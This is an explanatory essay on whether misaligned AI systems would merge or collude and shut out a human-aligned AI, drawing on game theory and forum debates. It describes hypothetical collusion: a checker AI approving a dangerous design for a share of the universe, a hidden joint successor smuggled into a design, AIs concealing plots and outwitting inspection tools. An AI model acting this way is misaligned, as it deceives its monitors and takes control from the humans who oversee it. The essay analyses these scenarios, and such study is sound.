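# Would misaligned AI systems merge with each other and leave human-aligned ones out?

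## What a merger between AI systems is, and how to tell whether a coalition is stable

In a merger between AI systems, two or more systems hand their resources to one agent, which pursues an agreed compromise between their goals. The idea is hypothetical. Writers on advanced AI took it up to learn how very capable systems with conflicting goals might avoid fighting each other, and because a deal among such systems could go badly for anyone outside it.

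Suppose there are three AI systems, X, Y and H. X began as software for managing freight and now values moving goods, whether or not anybody needs them. Y began as a mathematics research tool and now values proofs for their own sake. H acts for humanity. Each can plan years ahead and defend what it holds, and all three need the same electricity, land and chips. Of their combined strength in a conflict, X has 45%, Y has 35% and H has 20%, so no system can beat the other two together. War would use up a lot of everyone's resources, and a merger would avoid that. The merger could include all three systems or only two, and the pair that would worry humans is X and Y.

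X and Y are both *misaligned*, which means that their goals differ from what humans want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that uses the word for problems ranging from toxic speech and hallucination to AI agents that take unauthorized actions. X and Y are a far more extreme case than any of these, but the word still describes only how a system's goals differ from people's. Two misaligned systems can also have goals that differ from each other's, so X and Y are not necessarily allies. For Y, a world full of moving freight is no better than a world full of contented humans, since both use up energy that could have gone into proofs.

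H is *human-aligned*, meaning that it acts for humanity's interests. But it is a separate party from humans, with its own speed, hardware and negotiating ability.

### How a merger would work

In July 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *trade or merge?* to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai (2008) compared two ways companies can cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but adds what economists call agency costs, the losses that arise because managers and staff do not always serve the owners. Dai suggested that AI systems could merge without ongoing agency costs. They would build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores of how much an agent wants each possible outcome) and give it everything they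 own. They would need to check the new AI only once, during its construction.

Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) says the discussion has been going on "at least since 2009", but the SL4 message is from a year earlier.

Dai tentatively concluded from the comparison with companies that any society of AIs may end up merging voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals, whose goals average those of all the original AIs. In that first version, the merger would include H along with X and Y. But the argument only gives parties who already want to cooperate a reason to prefer merging to trading, so it doesn't give X and Y a reason to cooperate with everyone.

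X and Y would start the procedure by telling each other what they want and giving some reason to believe it. Those claims are hard to trust, because a party that overstates how much a term would hurt it may get a better one.

Then they bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* adopts political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiation to fighting, on terms close to each side's chance of winning. For example, suppose X would beat Y six times in ten, and the war would destroy 20 of the 100 units at stake. If each side cares only about its expected number of units, fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to X and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to Y. Both sides do better under any settlement that leaves X with more than 48 units and fewer than 68, including a 60–40 split that matches their odds of winning.

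Under terms of this kind, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, those with more power get more of what they want, even if people find that unfair. If all three systems merged on such terms, humanity's share would depend on H's strength. The number of people alive and the worth of their lives would count only through the goals H brings to the merger. A weighted average can also look fair to a party on paper and still be unacceptable, because the merged agent might drop whichever goal is harder to reach. A party that foresees this will refuse to join, as Dai noted in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008).

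Once X and Y agree on terms, they build a *joint successor*, a new AI designed to carry out the compromise, and both watch its construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, and much of the case for merging depends on that claim. Alternatively, X and Y can each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined goals. Dai expected this to work just as well if the parties can verify and enforce it, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. But he noted that once only two merged blocs remain, there is no third party left to trust, so merging could stop before it produces a singleton.

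A merger by rewriting leaves many machines running, so counting machines is a poor way to count agents. In SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), a transcript of a discussion about the future of AI, one speaker treats the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as a kind of singleton, although each is a separate intelligence, because they have something like merged values and would unite to stop any one of them that did something repulsive.

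In the last step, the parties transfer their resources to the successor. This is the obvious moment to cheat, since one party may transfer first and the other may not follow. Careful programming of the successor can reduce the danger. If only one party transfers its resources, the successor acts exactly as that party would have acted alone. The party that goes first then loses nothing if the other holds back, and the party that holds back loses the benefits of the compromise. This works only if the successor is really the system both parties believe they have built.

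The arguments in these texts rest on economics and on assumptions about what AI systems could verify, and none of the texts reports an experiment. Engineers already "merge" models by averaging the numerical weights of two neural networks, but this involves no agreement between agents about goals.

### Value handshakes, alliances, treaties and borders

Forum writers often call a deal to merge a *value handshake*. The entry *value handshakes* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, takes its account from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*. In that account, a human-made AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, an alien one wants thumbtacks, and both know that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they replace themselves with one agent that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

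AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?* uses the term more loosely. It suggests that two AIs with incompatible goals might divide the universe according to their military strength, and that they might merge if their goals are compatible. This seems inconsistent with Alexander's example, where the AIs merge even though their goals compete for all matter, though that depends on what "compatible" means. The narrower sense, an agreement to pursue compromise goals weighted by power, is the useful one for asking who joins a merger, because dividing territory has quite different consequences for outsiders.

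If X and Y divide territory, X fills its region with freight, Y fills its region with proofs, and each has a border to guard. If they sign a treaty, they promise to act in certain ways, such as leaving each other's power stations alone, and someone has to keep enforcing those promises. If they form an alliance, they fight a common opponent but keep their own forces and goals, and they can separate when the opponent is gone. X and Y remain separate powers under all of these arrangements, but not after a merger, when neither has an army to take back or a private goal to return to unless it has cheated.

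*Value handshakes* quotes Alexander, who names two advantages of merging over splitting the universe in half. Some resources suit one goal better than the other, and a merged agent can put each to its best use without any trade. It can also present a unified front to any third party that threatens it. In the case of X, Y and H, the third party is H. While X and Y are only allies, H can hope to make one of them a better offer later, but once they have merged, H faces a single opponent with 80 per cent of the strength.

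### When a coalition is stable

A *coalition* is any group that acts together, and the *grand coalition* is the group that contains everyone. Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of coalitions, assigns each possible group S a number v(S), the total its members can secure together without the rest. The theory assumes that agreements are binding, which a merger is supposed to make possible. In its simplest form, it also assumes that members can divide the total however they like, as people can with money.

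Three fruit growers, A, B and C, are thinking of sharing a cold store. A grower alone saves nothing. In thousands of dollars a year, the groups save:

- A and B together: v(A,B) = 70
- A and C together: v(A,C) = 50
- B and C together: v(B,C) = 30
- all three: v(A,B,C) = 90

The grand coalition, in which all three growers share, produces the most, but whether it holds depends on how they divide the 90. An equal split gives each of them 30. A and B could leave C out and have 70 between them, or 35 each. They therefore *block* the equal split, which means they have an alternative that they can carry out on their own and that is better for both of them.

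Now suppose A receives 45, B 30 and C 15. A and B together receive 75, more than the 70 they could make as a pair. A and C receive 60 and could make 50, B and C receive 45 and could make 30, and every grower receives more than they could make alone. No group can improve on this division for all its members, so it belongs to the *core*. In symbols, a division that pays each member i an amount xᵢ is in the core if the payments add up to v(N), where N is the grand coalition, and the payments to the members of every smaller group S add up to at least v(S).

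In this example, C stays in the coalition but gets only half of an equal share. C can receive at most 20 in the core, because A and B together must get at least 70 of the 90. An outsider can never claim more than it adds to the group, and X and Y would make the same calculation about H. Stability in this sense has nothing to do with fairness. A stable division may also not exist. In some games, including simple contests in which any majority can take everything, every possible division can be blocked by some group, so the core is empty.

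Two further terms describe how much a member matters to a coalition. A member is *pivotal* if its joining turns some losing coalition into a winning one. If X, Y and H have strengths of 45, 35 and 20, and winning takes more than half the total, any two of them can win together but none can win alone, so H is just as pivotal as X. If X grew to 55 at Y's expense, it could win alone and H would no longer be pivotal. A member's *Shapley value* is the amount it adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join. For the growers, the Shapley values are 40 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. This division is on the edge of the core, because A and B together receive exactly the 70 they could have had without C.

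In a conflict, what X and Y can secure without H depends on what H does. The growers' example leaves out this central complication, because A and B save 70 whatever C does.

The value of a coalition between X and Y, v(X,Y), depends on what the outsiders do. Suppose the whole prize is worth 100 and a merger of X, Y, and H would keep it intact. If H gives up without resistance, X and Y end up with 100. H then adds nothing by joining, so no division in the core gives H anything. If H fights and loses but destroys 30 units, X and Y end up with 70, so they could give H up to 30 to join peacefully and be no worse off. If H finds a fourth system to fight alongside it, X and Y might lose, and v(X,Y) could fall close to zero.

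Game theorists use conventions for how outsiders behave, and the choice of convention can decide the answer. A cautious convention sets v(S) at the most the group can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do. This counts every threat H could carry out, including those it would never want to. Another convention assumes that outsiders respond in their own interest. X and Y might then well conclude that H, which acts for humanity, would not wreck the planet humans live on. H's share in the grand coalition then shrinks, although its weapons are the same. So a claim that X and Y "would do better without H" is incomplete without an assumption about how H behaves once they have shut it out.

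### Humans at the table, or an AI that acts for them

Much of the published argument concerns deals between AI systems and people, and H is neither a person nor a misaligned system. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview with the legal scholar Peter Salib, the parties are humanity and misaligned AIs, and no AI negotiates on the human side. In the peaceful outcome of Salib's starting model, the two sides ignore each other. The AIs collect resources elsewhere, such as on Jupiter, and humans pursue their own goals.

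Dai's 2019 post is also mainly about people. It responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who compared future humans to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to offer, but they can live well if the residents are law-abiding, and Hanson hoped that robots would keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge do not need law among themselves, so humans cannot count on that law to protect them. This is a serious problem for humans in the retirees' position, but less clearly one for H, which might be one of the AIs that merge.

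According to AISafety.info, a value handshake could leave humanity "in an okay situation" if at least one of the AIs is aligned with humans, but a handshake among non-aligned AIs could leave humanity weaker if people are relying on those AIs to keep each other in check.

An argument about humans applies to H only if its premise is also true of H. Some arguments rest on the premise that people think slowly, cannot inspect a joint successor's code, and cannot rewrite their own goals to match an agreement. H may have none of these limitations. Other arguments rest on the premise that the party contributes too little to the bargain to be given a share, and these apply to H whenever H is weak. H may also be handicapped by being corrigible, meaning that it lets humans correct it or shut it down. X and Y would then have to consider how far they can rely on a commitment from H, since the people behind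 it could still change its mind.

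## The view that misaligned systems would join together and leave the human side out

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *AGI ruin* on LessWrong, a list of 43 points about why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Two of them concern the hope that several powerful AIs would hold each other in check. In point 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, each with different goals. He thinks the obvious equilibrium, the state that nobody has a reason to leave, is for the twenty to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

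His reason is that people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If system X can read system Y's code and establish that Y will keep a bargain as long as X does, then X can make its cooperation depend on that, and Y has a reason to be a system that keeps bargains. Humans can't run this check, so they can't tell an honest AI from a skilful liar, and an AI gains nothing from them by being honest rather than pretending to be.

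In point 35, Yudkowsky discusses plans that use one AI to police another. Suppose engineers ask one AI to design microscopic machines and a second AI to check the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The engineers hope the checker will report anything suspicious, since it doesn't value staples. But the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any agent that checks its designs, provided the designs get through, so it doesn't need to know what the checker wants. The checker verifies the commitment by working out how the designer reasons, and then approves the designs.

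Yudkowsky adds a version for readers who distrust commitments of this kind. The designer AI hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the checker AI. The checker is clever enough to find the code and see what it would do, but the engineers aren't. The hidden program is a joint successor to the two AIs, although they never negotiated it.

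Suppose the engineers would reward an honest report with a thousandth of the universe, and a failed plot would leave the checker with nothing. Half the universe is 500 times the reward, so a checker that wants as many paperclips as possible should approve the design if the plot has more than a one in 500 chance of succeeding. The offer is less tempting to a checker that would be almost satisfied with a modest supply of paperclips, because it can get most of what it wants by telling the truth. So the example depends on how greedy the systems are as well as on how well they read code.

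### How rivals could come to terms

The forum writer Thane Ruthenis defends the same conclusion in *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work). Ruthenis is answering people who expect misaligned AIs to be easy to set against each other because they have no loyalty to one another either.

One argument for this view is that superintelligences would be good at predicting each other. For any goal and situation, there is a best action that good reasoners find and poor reasoners miss in many different ways, so AIs should reason more alike as they improve. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, which would let them reach a deal without communicating. If one AI decides to conspire against humans and share the proceeds honestly, it can expect another to decide the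 same. If it plans to cheat, it must expect the other to plan that too, which would leave both worse off.

Ruthenis compares misaligned systems to two criminals who know each other well and, when questioned separately, invent the same alibi. A third criminal, whom they hardly know, tells a different story and gets the blame. The two had nothing against him but couldn't guess what he would say.

This argument relies on *logical decision theory*, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a reasoning procedure that other agents may share. That reliance is the weakest part of the case. Two perfect chess players also reason alike, and each still tries to beat the other. Predicting Y's choice helps X cooperate only if that choice is correlated with X's own. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that AIs don't need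 such a theory to cooperate by reading each other's source code. He also doubts that competition would push them towards adopting one. An AI benefits from keeping commitments that others can see and respond to, but he expects selection to work against an AI that makes real sacrifices to behave the same way when nobody is responding. Clever reasoning doesn't guarantee a deal either. Each AI has an incentive to make its demands depend as little as possible on the other's, so X and Y could commit to shares that add up to more than the whole.

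On this view, X and Y could build a joint successor even if they don't think alike. Ruthenis expects each superintelligence to solve the alignment problem for itself by working out how to write down its own goals exactly, even if it began as a mass of numbers nobody could interpret. X and Y could then specify the successor's compromise goals just as exactly. Humans in this scenario haven't solved alignment, so they can't tell whether a proposed successor has their goals. If one of the AIs gave them a solution, whether freely or under pressure, they couldn't tell whether it was real.

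Ruthenis admits that each AI might try to sabotage the successor during construction to make it favour that AI's own goals, but replies that nations sometimes manage joint projects such as treaties, and that cryptography might let the AIs approve a successor only if it has the agreed goals. Nobody has built such a guarantee. Nations also keep their armies if a treaty fails, whereas AIs that merge into a successor may have no similar fallback.

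Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, returned to the subject in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The argument about coalitions appears in the online supplement, where MIRI's *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* lists several ways for AIs to establish trust: they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI. Humans, it argues, could neither propose a trustworthy design nor recognize an untrustworthy one. The supplement is more cautious than point 34 about whether there will be twenty superintelligences, or even two. It considers this hard to predict, since a single AI might use an early breakthrough to dominate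 all its competitors.

Ruthenis finds the arguments from prediction and code plausible but unnecessary, because powerful AIs could talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to humans. Every round of talks gives those present a chance to protect their interests, and the terms gradually shift against whoever is missing. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) offers some guesses about what faster talks would involve. Instead of compressing a messy concept into one word, as a person does, an AI might send something like a function for recognizing the concept. Quick replies would also make small deals worthwhile. The post gives the example of giving up on using a copyrighted picture in a blog post because it would take too long to find out whether the owner would agree.

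A commenter with an engineering background doubts that the AIs would get the chance to negotiate. Companies could run each AI as a service that receives a request without context, answers it and forgets it. An AI that spends milliseconds on a hospital patient's treatment and then moves on to the stability of a building wouldn't know who had asked or whether anyone was watching, and would have no computing time left for plotting. This is a serious objection to the paperclip and staples story if the engineers run their checker that way. It doesn't apply to X and Y, which plan years ahead and already control their own resources.

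### The colonial analogy

Ruthenis illustrates the point about speed by asking the reader to imagine belonging to a pre-industrial tribe when two industrial nations arrive. The nations are old enemies who hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. You know the land, so you offer to lead one nation to its resources, or its rival into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is sensible and the nation considers it, but its envoys meet the rival several times before they next meet you. In one of those meetings, they hint at your hostility to the rival to win some other point. The rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less useful. It then makes a counter-offer better than anything you could have proposed, and the two nations settle in a deal that harms you.

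European powers sometimes behaved like this. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no African ruler present. In 1900, eight powers, several of them rivals, sent troops to put down the Boxer uprising in China.

An objector in the same comment thread argues that colonizers mostly competed with and fought each other, and that the peoples they met picked sides. The objector notes that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and thinks the choice of allies among the British, French, Dutch and later the Americans had a lot to do with it. Ruthenis asks how often such choices left colonized peoples better off. The objector claims only that outcomes varied greatly, not that the choices generally helped. Even the Cherokee lost most of their land when the United States drove them west in the 1830s.

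The history is good evidence that weak peoples can lose whether the strong ones cooperate or fight, and that the strong can make a deal over someone else's land without liking each other, but it is poor evidence for a merger. Several of the powers that marched on Beijing together in 1900 were at war with one another by the end of 1914, and each had kept its own army throughout. It is also hard to tell how much the speed of European diplomacy mattered, because the colonizers had better weapons, and in the Americas they brought epidemics that killed a large part of the population.

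The analogy also has no party in H's position. Such a party would be a third industrial nation, with its own fleet and embassies, whose government wanted the tribe to prosper.

### What the weak party brings

Even if humans could check every promise and attend every meeting, X and Y would still have to want to include them. In Ruthenis's scenario, none of the AIs cares about people for their own sake, and they would have to share the universe with each party they added. The AIs already have a workable deal among themselves, so they gain nothing by adding humans to it.

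MIRI also argues that two AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them without deciding that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who couldn't resist much. An AI that took people's possessions wouldn't get a reputation as a thief among other AIs, just as a farmer doesn't get one by taking eggs from a hen. MIRI also describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but it is easy to predict that the city's humans would eventually hold the power.

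The mice show how insecure property is when the owner can't defend it and nobody else will. Human infants can't defend property either, but many own it quite safely because capable adults care about them and will go to court for them.

### Which arguments apply to a human-aligned system

In MIRI's *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, a page about the fictional AI in their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect coordinating AIs to leave humans nothing unless one of the AIs already cares about them. MIRI's *What if there are lots of different AIs?* adds that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, they could perhaps make a great many AIs and get a tenth of the universe through a deal struck by the good ones. MIRI doesn't expect this to happen, because engineers grow modern AIs by training instead of designing them, and it thinks they are nowhere near hitting such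 a narrow target one time in ten. In its view, making many AIs would not help if they all had strange goals.

The leading holders of this view mainly doubt that a human-aligned AI will ever exist. They don't predict that misaligned systems would shut it out if it did.

If H exists and is a superintelligence that can read code and bargain as fast as X and Y, Point 34 gives no reason to exclude it. X might promise not to attack any system that can verify the promise and has verifiably promised the same in return. H and Y both meet that condition, though humans don't. The humans behind H still couldn't check anything themselves, but that matters less if H checks on their behalf and spends its share on them. X and Y also have to be able to trust H, which is harder if H is corrigible, as Dai has argued.

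The designer in the staples example offers half the universe to *any* agent that checks its work, including H. H would probably refuse the offer and report it, since people might get far more than half if they stay in control. But if H expected people to lose control anyway, half the universe for human purposes could be a very good offer.

The prediction argument applies even better to H. If all good reasoners converge, H does too, and it can take part in the silent deal. X and Y also can't single H out just because they reason alike. Any two of the three systems can win together, so if each concludes that it should join one partner and drop the other, they still have to settle which pair to form.

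H would be left out for being too slow only if it had to wait for people. If it had to ask a committee before accepting each clause, it would fall behind, much like the tribe in Ruthenis's story. Its overseers could avoid most of the delay by setting limits in advance and letting H negotiate within them.

The argument about shares applies to every party, including H. If 100 units are divided by strength, a merger of all three gives X 45, Y 35 and H 20. If X and Y shut H out without losses, X gets about 56 and Y about 44. But X would get about 69 (45/65 of the total) with H as its only partner, and Y would also do better with H than with X. On shares alone, H is the most attractive partner because it is the weakest one that can still decide the outcome. Losses from fighting can reverse this, since Y is likely to do more damage than H if left out. These figures also assume that whatever one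 system gets, another must lose, which is disputed.

MIRI's argument about leverage depends on H's strength. H can decide who wins if it has 20 per cent, but if it has 2 per cent and no way to do serious damage, it is in much the same position as the humans it represents, no matter how well it reads code.

In the comments on Ruthenis's post, the critic of the colonial analogy suggests instead that AIs at least partly aligned with people would form a natural coalition, because each could expect the others to choose humanity as common ground. The misaligned AIs would band together only in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War, and would probably fall out if they won. Such a coalition would give H potential allies, but it requires several partly aligned AIs, and X and Y care only about freight and proofs.

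X and Y have one reason to exclude H that no amount of skill would remove. In Ruthenis's scenario, people still supervise the AIs and hold the resources, so the conspirators' first job is to get rid of the people. H wouldn't join a plan to destroy the people it acts for, and it is the one system with a strong motive to warn them. X and Y could offer H a version that spares humanity, but they would gain less from it, and H might report the offer. They have good reason to keep H from finding out as long as a warning could get them shut down. Once people can no longer stop them, X and Y only have to deal with what H itself can do.

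## The view that misaligned systems have no more reason to join each other than anyone else

Two misaligned systems, X and Y, can keep a plot secret from a human-aligned system, H, only if they are already plotting together, and it isn't obvious that they would choose each other. X wants to move freight and Y wants to prove theorems. Each would take the other's energy if it could do so easily. To X, H is just another rival with a use for the same electricity. If X knows nothing else about the other two, it is as likely to ally with H against Y as with Y against H.

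In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, the forum critic of the colonial analogy describes misaligned AIs as selfish power-seekers with random long-term goals, which puts them at odds with each other almost by definition. Nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources, so systems with unrelated goals end up competing for the same land and chips, regardless of their attitude toward humans.

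In 2022, commenters debated this argument at length under a post by Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote several books on nanotechnology. Drexler argued that people could use many highly capable AI systems without the systems colluding against the people they serve. Yudkowsky brought up his twenty superintelligences again and thought it arrogant to imagine that people could get them to turn on each other. A critic whose arguments closely match jacob_cannell's answered that AIs with random goals have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans, assuming humans have some relevant power. Humans might not have that power, but H does, because it has 20 per cent of the strength.

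Yudkowsky answered that cooperation doesn't require similar goals. Two systems can gain from it unless their goals are almost exact opposites, so a system with goals about freight and one with goals about proofs can still gain by cooperating.

### Whether two rival AIs are in a constant-sum game

In a *constant-sum game*, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side can gain only what the other loses. The critic claimed that two AIs with long-term plans to rebuild the universe in different ways are in such a game, and that any coalition between them would last only until one became strong enough to overpower the other.

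A commenter posting as TekhneMakre, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, disagreed and wrote out the payoffs. With X and Y as the two players, they are:

| Outcome | X gets | Y gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X wins the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y wins the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total payoff drops to 0 if both are destroyed, so the game isn't constant-sum. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't make it constant-sum, because X doesn't care whether it loses to Y or both are destroyed, but Y does.

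The critic's claim would hold only if X considered Y's victory worse than mutual destruction. Suppose X's payoffs were 1 for winning, 0 if both died and −1 if Y won, and Y's payoffs were the reverse. Tossing a coin for the universe would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to X, the same as mutual destruction, and X would have no reason to help Y survive. With the payoffs in the table, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to X and destruction is worth 0, so X would take even a one per cent chance of winning over certain destruction. If people are about to switch off both systems, X and Y therefore have good reason to stop them together and settle who gets the universe later.

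The critic replied that mutual destruction almost never happens. Wars have winners, and the energy two AIs might use in fighting over the Earth is tiny compared with that of a galaxy. If neither X nor Y wins, someone else does. In the thread this third party was humanity, but it could also be H. One of the three then gets 1 and the other two get 0, so the total is always 1.

The critic's reply corrects the arithmetic, but players in a three-player constant-sum game can still gain by forming alliances. X and Y can improve their joint chances at H's expense, and X and H can do the same at Y's expense. The reply therefore supports the claim that X has no built-in reason to prefer Y to H as a partner, but not the claim that X and Y have nothing to gain from each other.

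The repaired game also assumes that one party takes everything. TekhneMakre pointed out that the payoffs don't add up to a constant if an AI's satisfaction isn't proportional to its share of the universe. Suppose X and Y would each get 90 per cent of the value of the whole universe from having half of it. An even fight is worth 0.5 to each of them, but an equal split is worth 0.9. This gives X a reason to compromise with Y, but X would have the same reason to compromise with H.

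The two sides disagreed partly because they pictured different situations. TekhneMakre had in mind people who could switch off both AIs, which gives the AIs a common enemy. The critic thought that people facing twenty far cleverer systems would have no such power, and that if they did, the AIs would see them as one more player to ally with or against. Both can be right, because a danger that threatens X and Y but not H gives X and Y a reason to join forces, and if X becomes the danger, Y and H have the same reason.

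### The prediction of two blocs

The critic who commented on Drexler's post also predicted that partly aligned AIs would form a bloc and that the rest would form a coalition against it. The critic said more about how the partly aligned bloc would hold together.

The partly aligned systems could have different faults. In the critic's example, one AI wants to preserve people but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to preserve people and increase it. The natural compromise is to preserve people and leave their capacity for pleasure unchanged. If the systems' faults rarely overlap, the bloc could treat people better than any of its members would alone. To find each other, the AIs might use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. An AI could then prove that it wants people to survive without revealing its other plans.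 But it would first need an exact statement of its own goals, which is hard to extract from a trained neural network.

Another participant in the thread still pictured the twenty systems killing everyone and dividing the universe, though people might have liked a little of what the systems built. The critic answered that an AI that wanted to increase people's power to act wouldn't kill them, because dead people have no power, but it might change them in ways they wouldn't want. How much a partly aligned AI protects people therefore depends on which human values it has picked up.

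The critic compared the aligned bloc to the democracies in the Second World War. Another commenter objected that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did most to win the war in Europe. The critic conceded that the Soviet Union had first sided with the Axis. It joined the Allies after Germany invaded it in 1941, which is better evidence that a common danger creates alliances than that shared values do.

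H has no such bloc to join while X and Y are the only other systems. A fourth system that ran hospitals and had come to value healthy people would be an obvious first partner for H. But X and Y would then each face a pair of allies, and would have more reason to join each other. So if the prediction is right, the misaligned systems may still end up on the same side, as Yudkowsky expects, though H would have an ally too.

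### Conditions that collusion needs

Many people in the field reject plans that use several AIs because they assume that very capable systems will always collude. Drexler's argument against this in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* requires only that some sets of such systems wouldn't collude, and they don't have to be enemies. Yudkowsky granted that such sets could exist among all possible minds, but asked whether people could produce one by training neural networks. They couldn't settle that question in a comment thread because it requires experiments.

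Drexler argues that collusion is likely to be fragile. Large human conspiracies are hard to keep together because somebody defects, and each additional AI is another possible defector. A system that wants people's trust might even gain by defecting, since it can earn some by exposing a rival's plot. Drexler adds that people can deliberately choose AIs that differ from each other, which he thinks "can almost guarantee" that the AIs fail to align with one another. But Adam Jermyn, another participant in the thread, thought collusion among copies of a single system reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling, but noted that many jobs call for systems that aren't copies.

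X and Y aren't copies, but there are only two of them. One commenter whom Drexler had convinced about large groups still expected two unconstrained systems to collude as they became more capable. X and Y also control their own resources, so no engineer decides who they work with or what they know. Drexler's argument is strongest earlier, when people still run the systems and no conspiracy has begun.

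The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that AIs could merge any time soon. He argued in a forum discussion that current AIs can't, so people needn't solve the problem of a perfectly coordinated AI coalition while they are still in charge and could leave it to smarter successors. Another commenter pointed out that engineers routinely merge models by combining their weights, and could also train a new model with the pooled data and computing power of two existing ones. Barnett answered that he meant a value handshake, and he doubted that combining weights reliably achieves one.

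Barnett is right that the two kinds of merging are different. But when his critic asked why the limits of today's models should be good evidence of how easily future agents will manage a value handshake, he gave no direct answer. The critic also asked how anyone could know that a solution would still exist after people had handed over control. Barnett admitted that he didn't know, and thought a problem that is neither imminent nor inevitable is best left to more intelligent minds with more information. If he is right about the timing, X, Y and H would be limited to alliances for some years, and H could keep trying to win over one of the other two.

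Jonathan Paulson, writing on LessWrong, questioned whether the proposed methods of merging would work. Dai's proposal has AIs average their utility functions, but Paulson thinks it increasingly likely that AIs won't have explicit utility functions. In that case, saying that AIs could merge their utility functions is not much better than saying that humans could. He is also skeptical of the idea that AIs could read each other's source code, which he compares to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. One AI could instead run a copy of another and watch what it does in various situations, but the copy might behave well only because it suspects a test. Paulson expects AIs to find it as hard as humans do to contain such tests safely.

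One reply to Paulson was that AIs with simple values, such as wanting paperclips, would have an advantage in overcoming these obstacles. That would put H at a disadvantage, because a joint successor needs some statement of each party's goals, and X might learn to specify exactly what counts as moving freight long before anyone can specify what is good for humanity. If Ruthenis is right that superintelligences will work out their own goals exactly, H can catch up, though its statement would probably be the longest. Another reply was that conquistadors overran much of the Americas while fighting each other, so AIs might defeat people with very little coordination. That is a reason to worry for humans even if Paulson is right, but it gives X no reason to prefer Y to H.

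If two misaligned AIs are run by different companies, each company has good reason to inspect its own AI and to keep its competitor's AI from inspecting it. The AIs would then be more transparent to their owners than to each other, which is a further obstacle to merging. One forum writer adds that most ways for AIs to build trust in each other would also help people oversee them. For example, if AIs plot by email, an investigator can pose as an AI and ask about the plan.

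A sceptic in the same discussion replied that an AI much cleverer than the inspection tools would get round them, and another commenter asked why people wouldn't use ever better AIs to improve the tools. It is unclear whether the tools would keep up. The secrecy between owners also matters less once X and Y have escaped their companies, since they could then choose to let each other inspect them. H might have the advantage if it is still under inspection, because its overseers could share what they have learned about it. They may well be reluctant, since the same information could help X attack H.

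### Balancing against the strongest

If goals don't decide which AI systems join each other, relative strength might. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared coalition politics to competition between species. When one species does very well, the others gain by evolving ways to counter it, and its lead shrinks. Similarly, if someone is taking over in politics, everyone else bands together to beat him.

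Millidge notes a big gap between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody. X, with 45 per cent of the strength, could beat Y or H alone but not both together, since they have 55 per cent between them.

Y and H also have a more immediate reason to pair up. If the winners divide their gains in proportion to strength, Y does better with H than with X, and H gets 36 per cent with Y but only 31 per cent with X. Y and H are each other's best choice, so the most likely pair is one misaligned system and the human-aligned one, with X left out. The figures show only an initial tendency, because X could try to split the pair by offering H more than its strength would earn, and Y could then improve its own offer. They also ignore the damage X could do as an enemy.

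Y and H would have to act in time, because if X reaches 55 per cent, it can beat both of them together. Millidge lists roughly equal power among the conditions for cooperation, and hopes that if most AIs are aligned, they will band together to stop the occasional one whose only goal is to make paperclips. He suggests making as many aligned AIs as possible. He offers this as a preliminary thought in an openly speculative talk.

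Merging could upset the balance. Millidge says that if agents can merge, the game theory changes a lot, and at some point agents may do better by joining a growing "super-mind". Weaker parties would then join the leader, making it harder to resist. He expects a mind that grows this way to reflect the values of those who join, because an agent that doesn't care about paperclips won't agree to make them. But this protects a party only if the others need its consent. If X and Y merge first, they have 80 per cent of the strength and don't need H's consent.

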